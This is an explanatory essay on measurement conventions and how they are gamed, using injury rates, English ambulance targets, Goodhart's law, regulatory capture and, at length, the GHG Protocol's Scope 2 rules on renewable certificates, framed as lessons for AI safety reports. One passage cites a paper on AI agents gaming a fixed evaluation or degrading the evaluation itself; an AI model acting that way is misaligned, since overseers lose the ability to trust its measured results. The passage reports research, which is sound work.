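# Who sets the measurement conventions for AI safety claims, and how they can be gamed

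## What is a measurement convention, and how can it be gamed without lying?

A measurement convention is an agreed rule for reducing a complicated situation to a figure or a verdict, where other reasonable rules would give a different result. Companies follow such rules when they report profits, workplace injuries and greenhouse gas emissions. AI companies follow them when they report that a new model is not dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. To judge a report like that, readers need to know the rule behind it, and it helps to know who wrote the rule.

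A capability test gives a model tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, and scores the results. Many capability tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method that researchers share to compare models. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. It may include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A safety report is a company's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and may include a claim that the model stayed below a threshold. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 critical studies and concludes that no benchmark is neutral, because every one mixes technical decisions with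 value judgements.

### Why a figure needs a rule

Some quantities have no true value to measure. Cattle produce beef, milk and methane, and no instrument can determine how much of the methane belongs to the milk. DNB's *Building a Primary Product-level Emissions Data Platform*, a white paper from a 2025 workshop in Amsterdam, lists three ways to split emissions between joint products: by mass, market value or carbon content. Each gives a different answer. Electricity poses a similar problem, because power from many plants mixes in the grid. A company can calculate its emissions from the grid's average or, under the "market-based method", from the contracts and certificates it has bought.

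Workplace injuries look easier, since people can at least count them. Suppose a site has 12 injuries in a year in which people work 1,000,000 hours there. Contractors suffer 7 of the injuries and work 400,000 of the hours. The usual American formula, set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, multiplies injuries by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked. (200,000 hours is what 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.) That gives three rates:

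- Everyone on the site: 12 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 2.4
- The company's own employees: 5 × 200,000 / 600,000 = 1.67
- The contractors: 7 × 200,000 / 400,000 = 3.5

Leaving out the contractors lowers the company's injury rate by about 30%, though nobody is safer and the company hasn't hidden or invented any injuries. The recording rule determines which rate is correct. Under *Covered employees* (2001), a regulation from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a company must record an injury to a contractor's worker if it supervises that worker day to day. If the contractor does the supervising, the contractor records the injury. So two sites with the same accidents can truthfully report rates of 2.4 and 1.67.

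The injury rate also shows the other choices that a convention has to make. There are six in all.

| Choice | What it settles | In an injury rate | In an AI capability test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | What counts | With or without contractors | Which models and which dangers |
| Unit | What the figure is expressed in | Per 200,000 or per 1,000,000 hours | Share of tasks solved, or length of task a model can finish |
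| Baseline | What to compare it with | Last year, or the industry average | An older model, or a person with a search engine |
| Test conditions | The circumstances of the measurement | A routine year, or one with heavy building work | Number of attempts, tools, time |
| Aggregation | How many results become one | One total, or deaths and grave injuries apart | Average score, or worst result |
| Evidence | Who checks, and against what | The company's own log, or an auditor with hospital records | The company's staff, or outside testers |

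Some of these matter less than they seem to. The reporting standard GRI (2018) lets companies use either 200,000 or 1,000,000 hours, so the site above could report 12 instead of 2.4. This does no harm, because the company must state which it used and any reader can convert. The baseline is harder to undo. The Bureau of Labor Statistics invents a machinery maker with a rate of 3.5 and compares it with real-looking averages: 4.5 for the whole industry, 6.5 for firms of similar size. The firm is 22% better than average or 46% better, and both statements are true. (Against the median firm of its size, at 4.9, it is 29% better.)

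Aggregation can hide even more, because a single injury rate counts a sprained wrist and a crushed hand alike. AI safety benchmarks have the same problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These rates are similar, but real users make hateful requests more often. After adjusting for this, the expected frequency of unrefused hateful requests is about six times that of unrefused self-harm requests.

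### Four ways to get a better figure

A company whose injury figure is too high can prevent injuries, which is hard, or do one of four other things that people tend to lump together as "gaming".

A company can shape the rule, such as by sitting on the committee that drafts it and arguing that contractors do not belong in the count. It can choose favourably within the rule, by having a contractor supervise the riskiest jobs. It can improve only what the rule measures. Or it can commit fraud and leave injuries out of the log. "Definitional gaming" here means shaping the rule or choosing within it to get a better reported result without falsifying data or improving the thing measured. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, liken gaming to tax avoidance and fraud to tax evasion. They recall a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory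 with a production target in tons makes one gigantic nail, which is real and which no regulation forbids.

Companies have an incentive to report low injury rates. BCSP's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* notes that a low rate can win a company contracts and safety awards. In American construction, according to Welch, Dong and colleagues, the rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by as much as 92% at the largest employers between 1988 and 1999. Over roughly the same years, the rate of injuries that led to restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from employers putting injured people on light work instead of sending them home. In Massachusetts, at least 14% of construction employers had also wrongly classed workers as independent contractors, so those workers' injuries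 were not counted.

The best-documented case of these behaviours occurring together is in English ambulance services. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines a target for ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within 8 minutes. From 2002 the government published ratings of each service, and chief executives of failing services risked losing their jobs.

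Each ambulance service could decide for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls put in that class varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that controllers chose the class according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Over four years, the number of services that met the target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes rose from 3 to 26, out of a little over 30. Less urgent calls had no 8-minute target, and only one service reached 75% of them within 8 minutes at the start of the period, and only one at the end. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" the recorded times.

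The inspectors detected the altered times with simple statistics. In honest records, the number of responses falls gradually as the minutes pass, but at some services it dropped abruptly just after 8 minutes. The inspectors used the calls between 7 and 8 minutes to predict how many should fall between 8 and 9. In most of the cases they judged significant, the recorded number was outside the range expected by chance. One service had spikes at every whole minute, including 8, because people had rounded times to the nearest minute. The inspectors estimated that even the most extreme corrections had added at most 6% to a service's performance, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999, so much of the improvement was real even at services that cheated.

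### Goodhart's law

The neglect of the less urgent calls is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the idea: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The simplest requires no bad behaviour. Write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the thing people care about. The cases with the highest M tend to be those where the noise was high, so their G is on average lower than M suggests. This happens with any imperfect measure. A measure can also fail at extreme values, where the relationship that held in ordinary cases no longer does. It can fail because the regulator's intervention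 breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher drills test technique. And it can fail because another party influences the measure to serve its own goals. This adversarial kind matters most for company reporting, but the first, statistical kind should also make readers wary of any result that a company has picked as the best of many.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), an essay on AI regulation, argues that where legal duties grow with assessed risk, AI developers have reason to engage in adversarial gaming, reducing their formal exposure to the rules without changing the real impact. The essay argues from incentives and does not measure how often firms do this.

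*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses "Goodhart" for an AI agent that games a fixed evaluation and "Campbell", after a related law about the corruption of social indicators, for an agent that degrades the evaluation itself. It presents its claims about the Campbell case as conjecture, but the distinction fits companies well. A better test will help if a company is gaming a fixed one, but it may not if the company also helps to design the better test.

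### Telling gaming from honest disagreement

People can also want different rules for good reasons. A manager who leaves out contractors may believe that a company should answer only for work it directs. Hood and Piotrowska accept that what counts as gaming varies with the social setting, and their largest case shows why. From the early 1990s, British governments had private firms borrow the money to build hospitals and schools, then paid those firms over 25 to 30 years. The governments argued that the firms would bear the cost of overruns and delays. The arrangement also kept debt off the government's books, up to £33 billion in 2016–17. A minister could sincerely believe the official argument and also welcome the lower reported debt.

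One sign that a party sincerely believes in a measurement rule is that it supports the rule even when the rule hurts its own figures. If a company's contractors have fewer accidents than its employees, leaving them out makes its accident rate look worse, so a company that still wants them left out is probably sincere. The timing of a change is also evidence. When Britain reported its defence spending for 2015, it included war pensions and some UN peacekeeping contributions for the first time. NATO's guidelines allowed this, and it helped Britain reach NATO's target of 2% of national income. The change would look less like gaming if Britain had made it in a year when it was comfortably above the target.

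An outcome that the measurement rule does not affect is a better check than either. Bevan and Hamblin suggest counting how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse. If that number stays flat while reported response times improve, something is wrong with the times. A company that argues for 1.67 but prints 2.4 beside it has given readers most of what they need to judge the claim, whatever its motives.

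Evidence from after the advantage disappears can also be informative, but it is seldom conclusive. British use of private finance peaked around 2008 and then fell, as new reporting requirements brought the debt into official estimates. But private borrowing also became more expensive after the financial crisis, so the accounting change may have contributed little to the fall.

### Why the measured help write the rules

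The DNB white paper illustrates three practical reasons to let companies help draft measurement conventions. First, they hold the data. A regulator can use default values for a product's emissions, but more accurate values require the producer's own records and methods. Second, they have the expertise, such as knowing how a steelworks blends batches until nobody can trace them. Third, a voluntary rule depends on companies adopting it. Workshop participants expected companies to invest in collecting data once consistent metrics let them show an advantage in trade or procurement.

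The trouble is in that last reason. If companies adopt the rules under which they look good, the rule-maker has to offer them such rules or go without users. Bevan and Hamblin saw a version of this problem in a recommendation by the Royal Statistical Society's working party that the people being measured should have substantial input. Providers strongly resist public rankings, they warned, and public rankings seem to be what made the English target work. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same 8-minute target without the rankings, and on average none of them reached even 60% of calls in time. (Wales lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, and missed those as well.)

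The general term for this danger is capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the parties it regulates or measures instead of the public. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. A rule that costs each citizen a few pennies may be worth millions to a handful of firms, so the firms have a strong reason to organise and lobby, while citizens have little reason even to find out about it. Stigler concluded that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit".

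The main objection is that an industry can influence a rule, or even benefit from it, without the rule harming the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, re-examine Stigler's evidence that American states set stricter truck weight limits where railway freight routes were short and trucks competed with trains. Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. But states with long freight routes may also be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, and a legislature that cared only about safety might have written the same limits. Stigler also assumed that whatever benefits an industry harms the public, but a rule can benefit both. And within a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of regulation as a barrier against competitors.

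Later writers ask for more proof. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business historian David Moss define capture as regulation repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, which quotes this definition, adds that most claims of capture make no rigorous attempt to establish the cause. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, says capture ranges from weak to strong, and suggests identifying the public interest from the statute the regulator is supposed to carry out.

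That last suggestion is hard to apply to measurement conventions, because private bodies write many of them. These bodies include the GHG Protocol, whose rules most companies use to count their emissions, and the European standards organisations that draft technical standards to support the EU's AI law. Where a private body has no statute to carry out, the nearest substitute is the purpose it published for the rule. A critic who alleges capture then has to show that the rule departs from that purpose, that the departure favours the companies, and that the companies brought it about.

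## How did the same electricity come to have two emissions figures?

The GHG Protocol began with companies that wanted to count their emissions but had no agreed way to do it. In 1997 the oil company BP announced that it would use an internal market in emission permits to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. It first had to measure its emissions, and like most of the industry it had no uniform standard for doing so. Governments had rules for counting a whole country's emissions, but Green (2010) explains in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* that they disagreed too deeply about emissions trading to set rules for individual companies' accounts.

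Two private organisations filled the gap. In October 1998 the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental group in Washington, joined BP, General Motors and Monsanto in publishing a call for companies to measure and openly report their emissions. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), a business association in Geneva, had a similar plan, and neither wanted two competing standards. In WRI's history of the project, *Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, David Moorcroft of the WBCSD recalls talking it over with WRI's Janet Ranganathan in a pub. According to WBCSD's *GHG Management*, the steering group set up by the two organisations included the environmental groups WWF and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, and the companies Shell, Norsk Hydro and Tokyo Electric.

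Moorcroft told Green that business should take part because companies that leave the job to regulators are "stuck with whatever comes out", and because influencing a rule early is much easier than undoing it later. His account describes an attempt to shape the rule, but it does not prove that companies bent it. Green reports that people took part as individuals and not as delegates, and that the first firms to join mostly wanted to lead on climate. However, she relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the process, who would probably remember it kindly. GHG Protocol's *Funders* lists BP, Shell, Texaco, Ford and General Motors among the backers of the 2004 edition of the rules, alongside the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the MacArthur Foundation.

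### Three scopes

The first edition of the Protocol's Corporate Standard came out in September 2001 and listed over 300 contributors from some 200 organisations. One of the harder questions they faced was which emissions belong to which company. A carmaker burns gas in its own paint shop, buys electricity from a coal plant and buys steel from a mill. The Standard sorts these into three groups:

- Scope 1: emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the paint shop.
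- Scope 2: emissions released in generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3: all other indirect emissions, such as those of the steel mill. Reporting these was voluntary.

The idea that a company's Scope 2 emissions could depend on what it had bought was in the 2004 edition of the Standard, eleven years before the Protocol wrote detailed rules for it. As the GHG Protocol (2023) quotes the text, that edition recommended that companies obtain an emission factor, meaning the emissions per unit of electricity, from their specific supplier, and use a regional or grid average only if the supplier had none. It also described the aluminium company Alcoa buying renewable energy certificates in the United States to reduce its emissions. A renewable energy certificate is a tradable claim to the "renewable" attribute of one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity,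 and its owner can sell it separately from the power.

### Two ways to count one supply

Nobody can trace a unit of grid power to a particular plant, so the location-based method uses an average. A company divides a year's total emissions from all the plants that supply the grid by the electricity they supplied, then multiplies the result by the amount of electricity it used. If the plants on a grid supply 1,000,000 MWh and emit 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the average is 0.4 tonnes per MWh, and a company that uses 100,000 MWh reports 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000 tonnes.

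Under the market-based method, the company uses the emission factors of the generators it has contracts with or holds certificates from. A wind farm that generates 100,000 MWh can issue 100,000 certificates. If the company buys them all at $3 each, it pays $300,000 and applies the wind farm's emission factor of zero to all its electricity. It reports 100,000 × 0 = 0 tonnes.

Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui stress in *Creative accounting* (2018) that the purchase does not change how the electricity is delivered or consumed. The company has bought only the right to use the wind farm's emission factor. In the example, it pays $7.50 for each tonne it removes from its report. On a grid twice as dirty, the same certificates would remove 80,000 tonnes at $3.75 each, so companies on the dirtiest grids pay the least per tonne.

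For the accounts to add up, somebody else has to report the 40,000 tonnes. If the wind farm is on the same grid, the other users can no longer count its power as part of their supply. They have to use the "residual mix", which is the average emissions rate of the electricity that nobody has claimed: 400,000 tonnes / 900,000 MWh = 0.444 tonnes per MWh.

| | Electricity used (MWh) | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
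| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company with certificates | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Everyone else on the grid | 900,000 | 360,000 | 400,000 |
| Whole grid | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The total is the same either way, because the certificates only move emissions from one set of accounts to another. But if the other users still apply the grid average of 0.4, they report 360,000 tonnes, and nobody reports the remaining 40,000.

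### The argument over certificates

Supporters of certificates argue that because grid power cannot be traced to its source, a contract can be used to assign one. *Guidance for Participation in the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Update Public Consultation* (2025), from Center for Resource Solutions, makes this case and adds that the market-based method captures the buying decisions that drive clean or polluting generation. The Center has a stake in the answer because it certifies renewable energy certificates. A company also cannot choose what its local grid burns. Under the location-based method, a company that pays extra for wind power reports the same emissions as a neighbour that uses as much electricity and pays nothing extra, so it has little reason to keep paying.

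The practical argument is that demand from companies pays for new clean power. Energy Peace Partners' *Supporting the Next Generation of the GHG Protocols* credits the 2015 rules with launching a global voluntary market. According to the paper, commercial and industrial customers have procured 64.5 gigawatts of new carbon-free capacity in the United States since 2014, 41% of the clean capacity added there in that time. This figure doesn't show how much of that capacity developers would have built anyway, and most studies have found that certificates bought on their own add little new capacity.

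Matthew Brander of the University of Edinburgh, the best-known critic, compares buying a certificate to paying a fitter colleague for the right to say that you cycled to work when you drove. He and his co-authors imagine two identical companies. One buys certificates for all its electricity. The other spends the same money on efficiency and cuts its electricity use by 10%. With the numbers above, the second company uses 90,000 MWh and reports 36,000 tonnes by location, or 40,000 tonnes by the market-based method at the residual mix of 0.444. An investor who compares the market-based figures sees zero for the first company and 40,000 tonnes for the second, and prefers the first, though only the second has reduced the demand on fossil fuel plants.

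Much of this disagreement is about what a company's emissions figure is for. The Protocol's 2015 rules defend certificates by arguing that a corporate inventory only has to divide existing emissions among companies without counting any twice. On that view, additionality, the condition that a purchase caused clean generation that would not otherwise have happened, matters only when measuring the effect of a particular project. Brander and his co-authors reply that an inventory is useless for decisions unless it reflects the emissions the company causes.

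Their reply is strong, but it also counts somewhat against the grid average. Suppose half the power on the example grid comes from wind and half from fossil fuel plants that emit 0.8 tonnes per MWh. If the company saves 10,000 MWh and the fossil fuel plants cut their output in response, emissions fall by 8,000 tonnes, but the company's location-based figure falls by only 4,000. Brander and his co-authors accept that the average is imperfect and recommend it as the best method available. The location-based figure does at least fall when a company uses less electricity, but not when it only buys certificates.

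### The compromise of 2015

By the early 2010s companies were counting Scope 2 both ways, and the Protocol set out to write proper rules. The World Resources Institute's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Guidance* describes a four-year effort with input from more than 200 representatives. The working group was open to anyone interested. Supporters of contractual emission factors, which come from a company's contracts and certificates, wanted the accounts to reflect what companies had chosen to buy. A group of academics and carbon accountants wanted to use only the grid average.

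The critics published their open letter against contractual emission factors before the Protocol had finished its Guidance, which dates from January 2015. *Open Letter on the Issue of GHG Accounting for Scope 2* (Gillenwater, 2013) announced the letter on 16 December 2013, though later writers often date it to 2015. Michael Gillenwater, who heads the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a training body for carbon accountants, co-wrote the letter.

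The Protocol's draft offered a compromise, dual reporting, in which companies would publish both figures. Brander, Ascui and colleagues, in *Response to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Consultation on Draft Scope 2 Guidance*, called this an error of judgement. They expected readers to misunderstand the two numbers, and companies to go on double counting because they would not apply the rules accurately. They proposed a single, location-based figure. A company that had really caused new renewable generation could report the resulting reduction separately, using a method that tests for additionality. In case the Protocol insisted on two figures, they also asked for some safeguards:

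- Companies should give both figures equal prominence, and not put the location-based one in a footnote.
- They should set and report reduction targets for both figures.
- They should compare suppliers only on location-based figures.
- They should use contractual factors only with evidence that doing so causes additional renewable generation.

There was a reasonable case for two figures. EDF Energy's *Carbon reporting* (2015), subtitled "why two numbers are better than one", says a company can cut its emissions from electricity by using less of it or by shifting to low-carbon supply. Using less lowers the company's location-based figure, while shifting supply through a contract with a wind farm usually lowers only the market-based one. A reader who has both figures can see how much of a company's improvement comes from its contracts.

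GHG Protocol's final *Scope 2 Guidance* kept dual reporting and set eight quality criteria for contracts and certificates. But it did not require additionality, so the certificates could come from a dam that had been running for decades, or from a wind farm that government subsidies already paid for. It also let companies pick a single method for their reduction targets and for reporting to their customers.

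That freedom undid much of the compromise. Suppose the company in the example also has 60,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, for a total of 100,000. It can set a target of cutting that total by 40%, measure it by the market-based method, and meet it with one $300,000 purchase. It must still publish the 40,000 tonnes somewhere, but the headline will be about the target. Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui name Unilever, Marks and Spencer, Nestlé and Philips as companies that used contractual factors to meet their targets. The three researchers also examined 2016 data on 2,000 of the world's largest listed companies and found 97 that used the market-based method to report lower emissions, by 22.2 million tonnes in all.

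The authors of the open letter went on collecting signatures after the Guidance came out. Gillenwater (2015), in *Have you fallen for the green power accounting shell game?*, wrote that reported emissions could now fall while actual emissions stayed the same, though he called the shell game "unintentional". One signatory was the Climate Action Reserve, an American registry for carbon offsets. Climate Action Reserve's *Open Letter on Scope 2 GHG Reporting* (2015) objects that a company with enough certificates could report as if it had used no electricity at all, and urges companies to use the grid average. The Reserve supports market-based climate policy, so it was not objecting to markets as such. (It does have an interest of its own, since companies can spend the same money on offsets.)

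Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui list capture among several possible explanations for this. They note that companies with a commercial interest in certificates partly funded the Protocol, and that the Guidance seems to have been its first standard with large financial consequences for particular groups. The funders of the Guidance were EY, H&M, Microsoft, Walmart, the EPA and Britain's environment department. The EPA ran its own green power programme, which gave it a reason to overlook the problems. But the three critics also cite the British department's guidelines as an exception to the general acceptance of the market-based method.

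The companies clearly benefited, and there is a good argument that the Guidance departs from the Protocol's own principles of accuracy and relevance. The evidence that the companies brought this about is much weaker. The critics think it "likely" that the organisations with the most at stake put the most time into the working group, but they do not document who pressed for what. The Protocol had also recommended supplier-specific factors since 2004.

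### Meta's two figures

The two methods can produce very different figures. In 2024 the Financial Times examined the emissions accounts of Meta, the owner of Facebook, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech’s bid to rewrite the rules*. Meta said it had already reached "net zero" emissions in its energy use, and its 2023 sustainability report gave a net figure of 273 tonnes for the previous year. Calculated by location, its electricity emissions were 3.9 million tonnes, about 14,000 times as much.

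Under the 2015 rules, a certificate has to come from the same broad region, such as North America, as the electricity it covers, but it doesn't have to come from the same grid or the same hour. A data centre in Virginia, where the grid burns a lot of coal and gas, can cover the power it uses at night with certificates for solar power generated in Nevada during the day. American certificates had cost less than $5 each since at least 2022.

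Meta relied on more than cheap certificates to reach 273 tonnes. It told the newspaper that it had invested in more than 8 gigawatts of operating renewable projects, and that it matched most of its electricity with renewable investments, including certificates, on the same grids as its data centres. Even Gillenwater accepts that a long-term contract can have real environmental value if it demonstrably leads to new capacity. But the market-based method counts electricity as zero-emission whether a company made a new wind farm possible or paid $3 a certificate for the output of an old dam, so readers cannot tell from the 273 tonnes how much of Meta's effort was of either kind.

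### How a voluntary rule gained the force of law

When Green described the Protocol in 2010, nobody checked whether companies followed it and there was no penalty for breaking it. Users could even leave out non-essential parts they disliked, and Green thinks this made agreement easier by lowering the stakes. At the time, the Protocol's website listed 18% of the 100 largest American companies as users. Cullenward (2026) reports in *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* that more than 90% of the largest 500 now use it.

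Other organisations made the rules harder to avoid by building on them. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures, adopted the Scope 2 Guidance, so companies answering its questionnaire encountered both methods even if they had never consulted the Protocol. The Science Based Targets initiative, a private body through which companies set climate targets, also relies on the Protocol's accounting.

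Governments followed, according to Cullenward, who reports that the European Union has integrated the Protocol into its financial regulation and California into a mandatory disclosure regime for companies doing business there. He sits on the Protocol's standards board and has filed a formal complaint about how the organisation is run, but others give a similar account of its legal reach. ESG Today's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol* reports that the EU's sustainability reporting standards refer to it, as do those of the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes global disclosure rules for investors. A British advisory committee told the Protocol that such references make due process more important and asked for more time for consultation, in comments on the website of the accounting regulator FRC.

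When lawmakers refer to a private standard, they adopt rules written for companies that chose to follow them. In 2001, a company could ignore a clause it disliked. The same clause may now be legally binding, so the company has much more reason to put money and staff into the Protocol's current revision of its Scope 2 rules.

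## Did buying certificates cut emissions, or only the reported figure?

A company that buys certificates lowers its market-based figure at once, but it lowers emissions only if the purchase is additional, meaning that it leads to clean generation that would not have happened otherwise. A finished wind farm costs little to run, so its owner will generate whenever the wind blows, with or without income from certificates. For wind and solar, additionality therefore depends mostly on whether that income leads investors to build more.

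### Spare certificates

Suppose the wind farms already on a grid can issue 10 million certificates a year, and companies want 2 million. The owners have 8 million left over, so they will accept almost any price that covers the paperwork. If companies then want 4 million, the owners sell another 2 million certificates without generating any more electricity. Buyers don't have to pay enough to make another wind farm worth building until demand passes 10 million.

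Brander and colleagues estimated that demand for certificates would have to grow a hundredfold before it affected supply. They based this on the 22.2 million tonnes of emissions that 97 large companies had removed from their reports. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, that corresponds to about 55 million MWh, or about 1% of the world's renewable generation in 2015.

This probably overstates the surplus, because those 97 companies were not the only buyers and a company in Ohio cannot use certificates from a Norwegian dam. The American market is tighter. O'Shaughnessy (2025), in *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, a report for the EPA's green power programme, finds that voluntary purchases in 2023 equalled 44% of US renewable generation other than hydropower. Utilities also need certificates to meet state quotas. National certificate prices were between $0.50 and $1.50 for much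 of the 2010s and at times passed $4 in 2022, as one would expect if the surplus were shrinking.

The critics' comparison of two identical companies depends on this surplus. Company A buys certificates and reports a 30% cut in its total emissions. Electricity must have made up 30% of that total, so Company B, which saves 10% of its electricity, cuts its total by only 3%. A might deserve to report the larger cut if its money had paid for new wind farms, but it has cut no emissions if its certificates came from the surplus.

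### What wind investors counted on

In *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market* (2014), Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein tested whether income from certificates changed investment decisions. They modelled the costs and revenues of 248 wind facilities registered with Green-e, the largest American certification programme for green power, using the wind at each site, local power prices and the federal tax credit. They then added certificate income of $2.10 per MWh nationally and $6.70 in the West.

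Certificates made a few of the projects profitable if investors could count on those prices for all 25 years of a project's life. But investors could rarely get a contract for longer than three years, and they reported that they usually valued certificates without a contract at zero. With only three years of income, the effect was too small to see on a chart. For each MWh of yearly output, three years of certificates at the national price bring in $6.30, while ten years of the tax credit at $21 bring in $210.

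Investors built some of the facilities even though they looked unprofitable in the model, most likely because of state quotas. About 96% of the capacity in the sample could also sell certificates to utilities that needed them to comply with state law, and those utilities do sign long contracts. Voluntary buyers seem to have received the certificates that were left over.

An earlier paper, *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment* (Gillenwater, 2013), simulated investment decisions using inputs estimated from interviews with investors and other wind professionals. In the simulation, even dramatic rises in certificate prices had little effect on investors without long-term contracts, so the higher prices of 2022 are not enough to show that buying certificates cut emissions. However, both studies describe wind power around 2010, and solar certificates often trade at a separate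 price.

### Company accounts without the certificates

Bjørn, Lloyd, Brander and Matthews (2022) applied this research to the accounts of 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative. The companies reported a 31% fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019, according to University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022). Certificates accounted for two-thirds of that fall. Without them, it was about 10%. If the companies kept using certificates in the same way, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts they had pledged would not be real either, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute as *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*.

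The study measured how much companies relied on certificates, but it took the conclusion that certificates rarely add generation from earlier work, much of it by Gillenwater and Brander. Its two-thirds figure is therefore only as reliable as that work.

*Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that Scope 2 emissions at US public companies have fallen since 2021 under both the location-based method, which ignores certificates, and the market-based method, which counts them. The fall was sharper under the market-based method. Part of the location-based fall comes from cleaner grids, for which the companies can't take much credit.

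Stricter rules on certificates would change the result for many companies. In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) recalculated the Scope 2 emissions of 206 companies with three restrictions on certificates, based on the plant's distance, its age and whether the buyer had a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined cut up to 2022 shrank only from 21% to 17%, presumably in part because the restrictions also disqualify certificates from the base year, which raises the starting figure. But the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. A few companies would look better because they had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones.

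The idea of requiring proof predates the Protocol's 2015 Guidance. In 2008 Britain's environment secretary announced that companies should use the grid average unless their supplier could prove that the carbon benefits were additional. The University of Edinburgh Business School reproduces the statement.

### Long contracts and the 100 gigawatts

A power purchase agreement is a contract, usually for 10 to 20 years, that fixes a price for a project's power. Companies mostly sign "virtual" agreements, in which they take no delivery of the power but usually receive the certificates. Suppose a wind farm's fixed price is $30 per MWh. When the market price is $20, the company pays the wind farm the $10 difference. When the market price is $45, the wind farm pays the company $15. The wind farm earns $30 either way, which makes it much easier to borrow money for construction.

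*Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025), by CEBA, the trade association of large American clean energy buyers, modelled this effect on 251 operating wind and solar projects using power prices from 2015 to 2024. It set the contract price so that payments in the two directions cancelled out over the contract's life. Even so, a contract significantly reduced the chance that a project would go two years without earning enough to cover its debt payments. Certificates alone, at $2.74 each, helped less, though CEBA found that steady income from them could still make a significant difference for many projects when power prices were low. This is decent evidence that contracts reduce risk, but the model covers only projects that were built, so it cannot show how many developers would have given up without a contract.

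CEBA also makes a much larger claim, that companies signed deals for over 100 gigawatts of clean energy between 2014 and 2024, or 41% of all the clean capacity added to the US grid in that time. (Energy Peace Partners gave the same 41% for a total of 64.5 gigawatts.) But signed deals include plants that aren't finished. O'Shaughnessy cites CEBA's own count from mid-2024, when its members had committed to 84 gigawatts, of which 43 were operating. He estimates that long-term contracts with voluntary buyers supported about 23% of the wind and solar output added over the decade.

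Even 23% would be a large contribution if the contracts caused it. But a project with a corporate contract might otherwise have found another buyer, or it might have taken a grid connection that another project would have used. The 100 gigawatts is also not a measure of the accounting rules' effect, because subsidies and falling costs encouraged the same deals. O'Shaughnessy argues that most companies would not sign these contracts without the voluntary market in renewable energy, which is a fair point in the rules' favour.

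### Attempts to measure the effect

O'Shaughnessy estimates that voluntary buyers "drove" 7–25% of US renewable generation from 2014 to 2023. For the lower end, he calculates that certificates raised project revenues by 8–14% and assumes that each 1% of extra revenue brings 2–3% more supply. That gives 17–43% of the renewables built outside state quotas, or 7–18% of the total. For the upper end, he also credits voluntary buyers with all the power sold under their long contracts. He says these are not estimates of how much of that generation would have been missing without the buyers. He argues more broadly that developers' profit margins are so thin that billions of dollars in extra revenue must have had some effect.

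Brander (2025) objects that the ratio of 2–3 relies on a 2011 working paper about certificates for state quotas, where investors can be surer of future prices, and that the method assumes its conclusion. The estimate depends heavily on this ratio. If 1% more revenue brought only 0.5% more supply, the same calculation would attribute about 2–3% of the total to certificates.

In *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth*, Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues (2023) estimated how much a county's installed renewable capacity rose with each extra megawatt under contract. They used data from 2,313 American counties from 1990 to 2021 and controlled for lasting differences between counties, nationwide changes, state quotas, incomes and gas prices.

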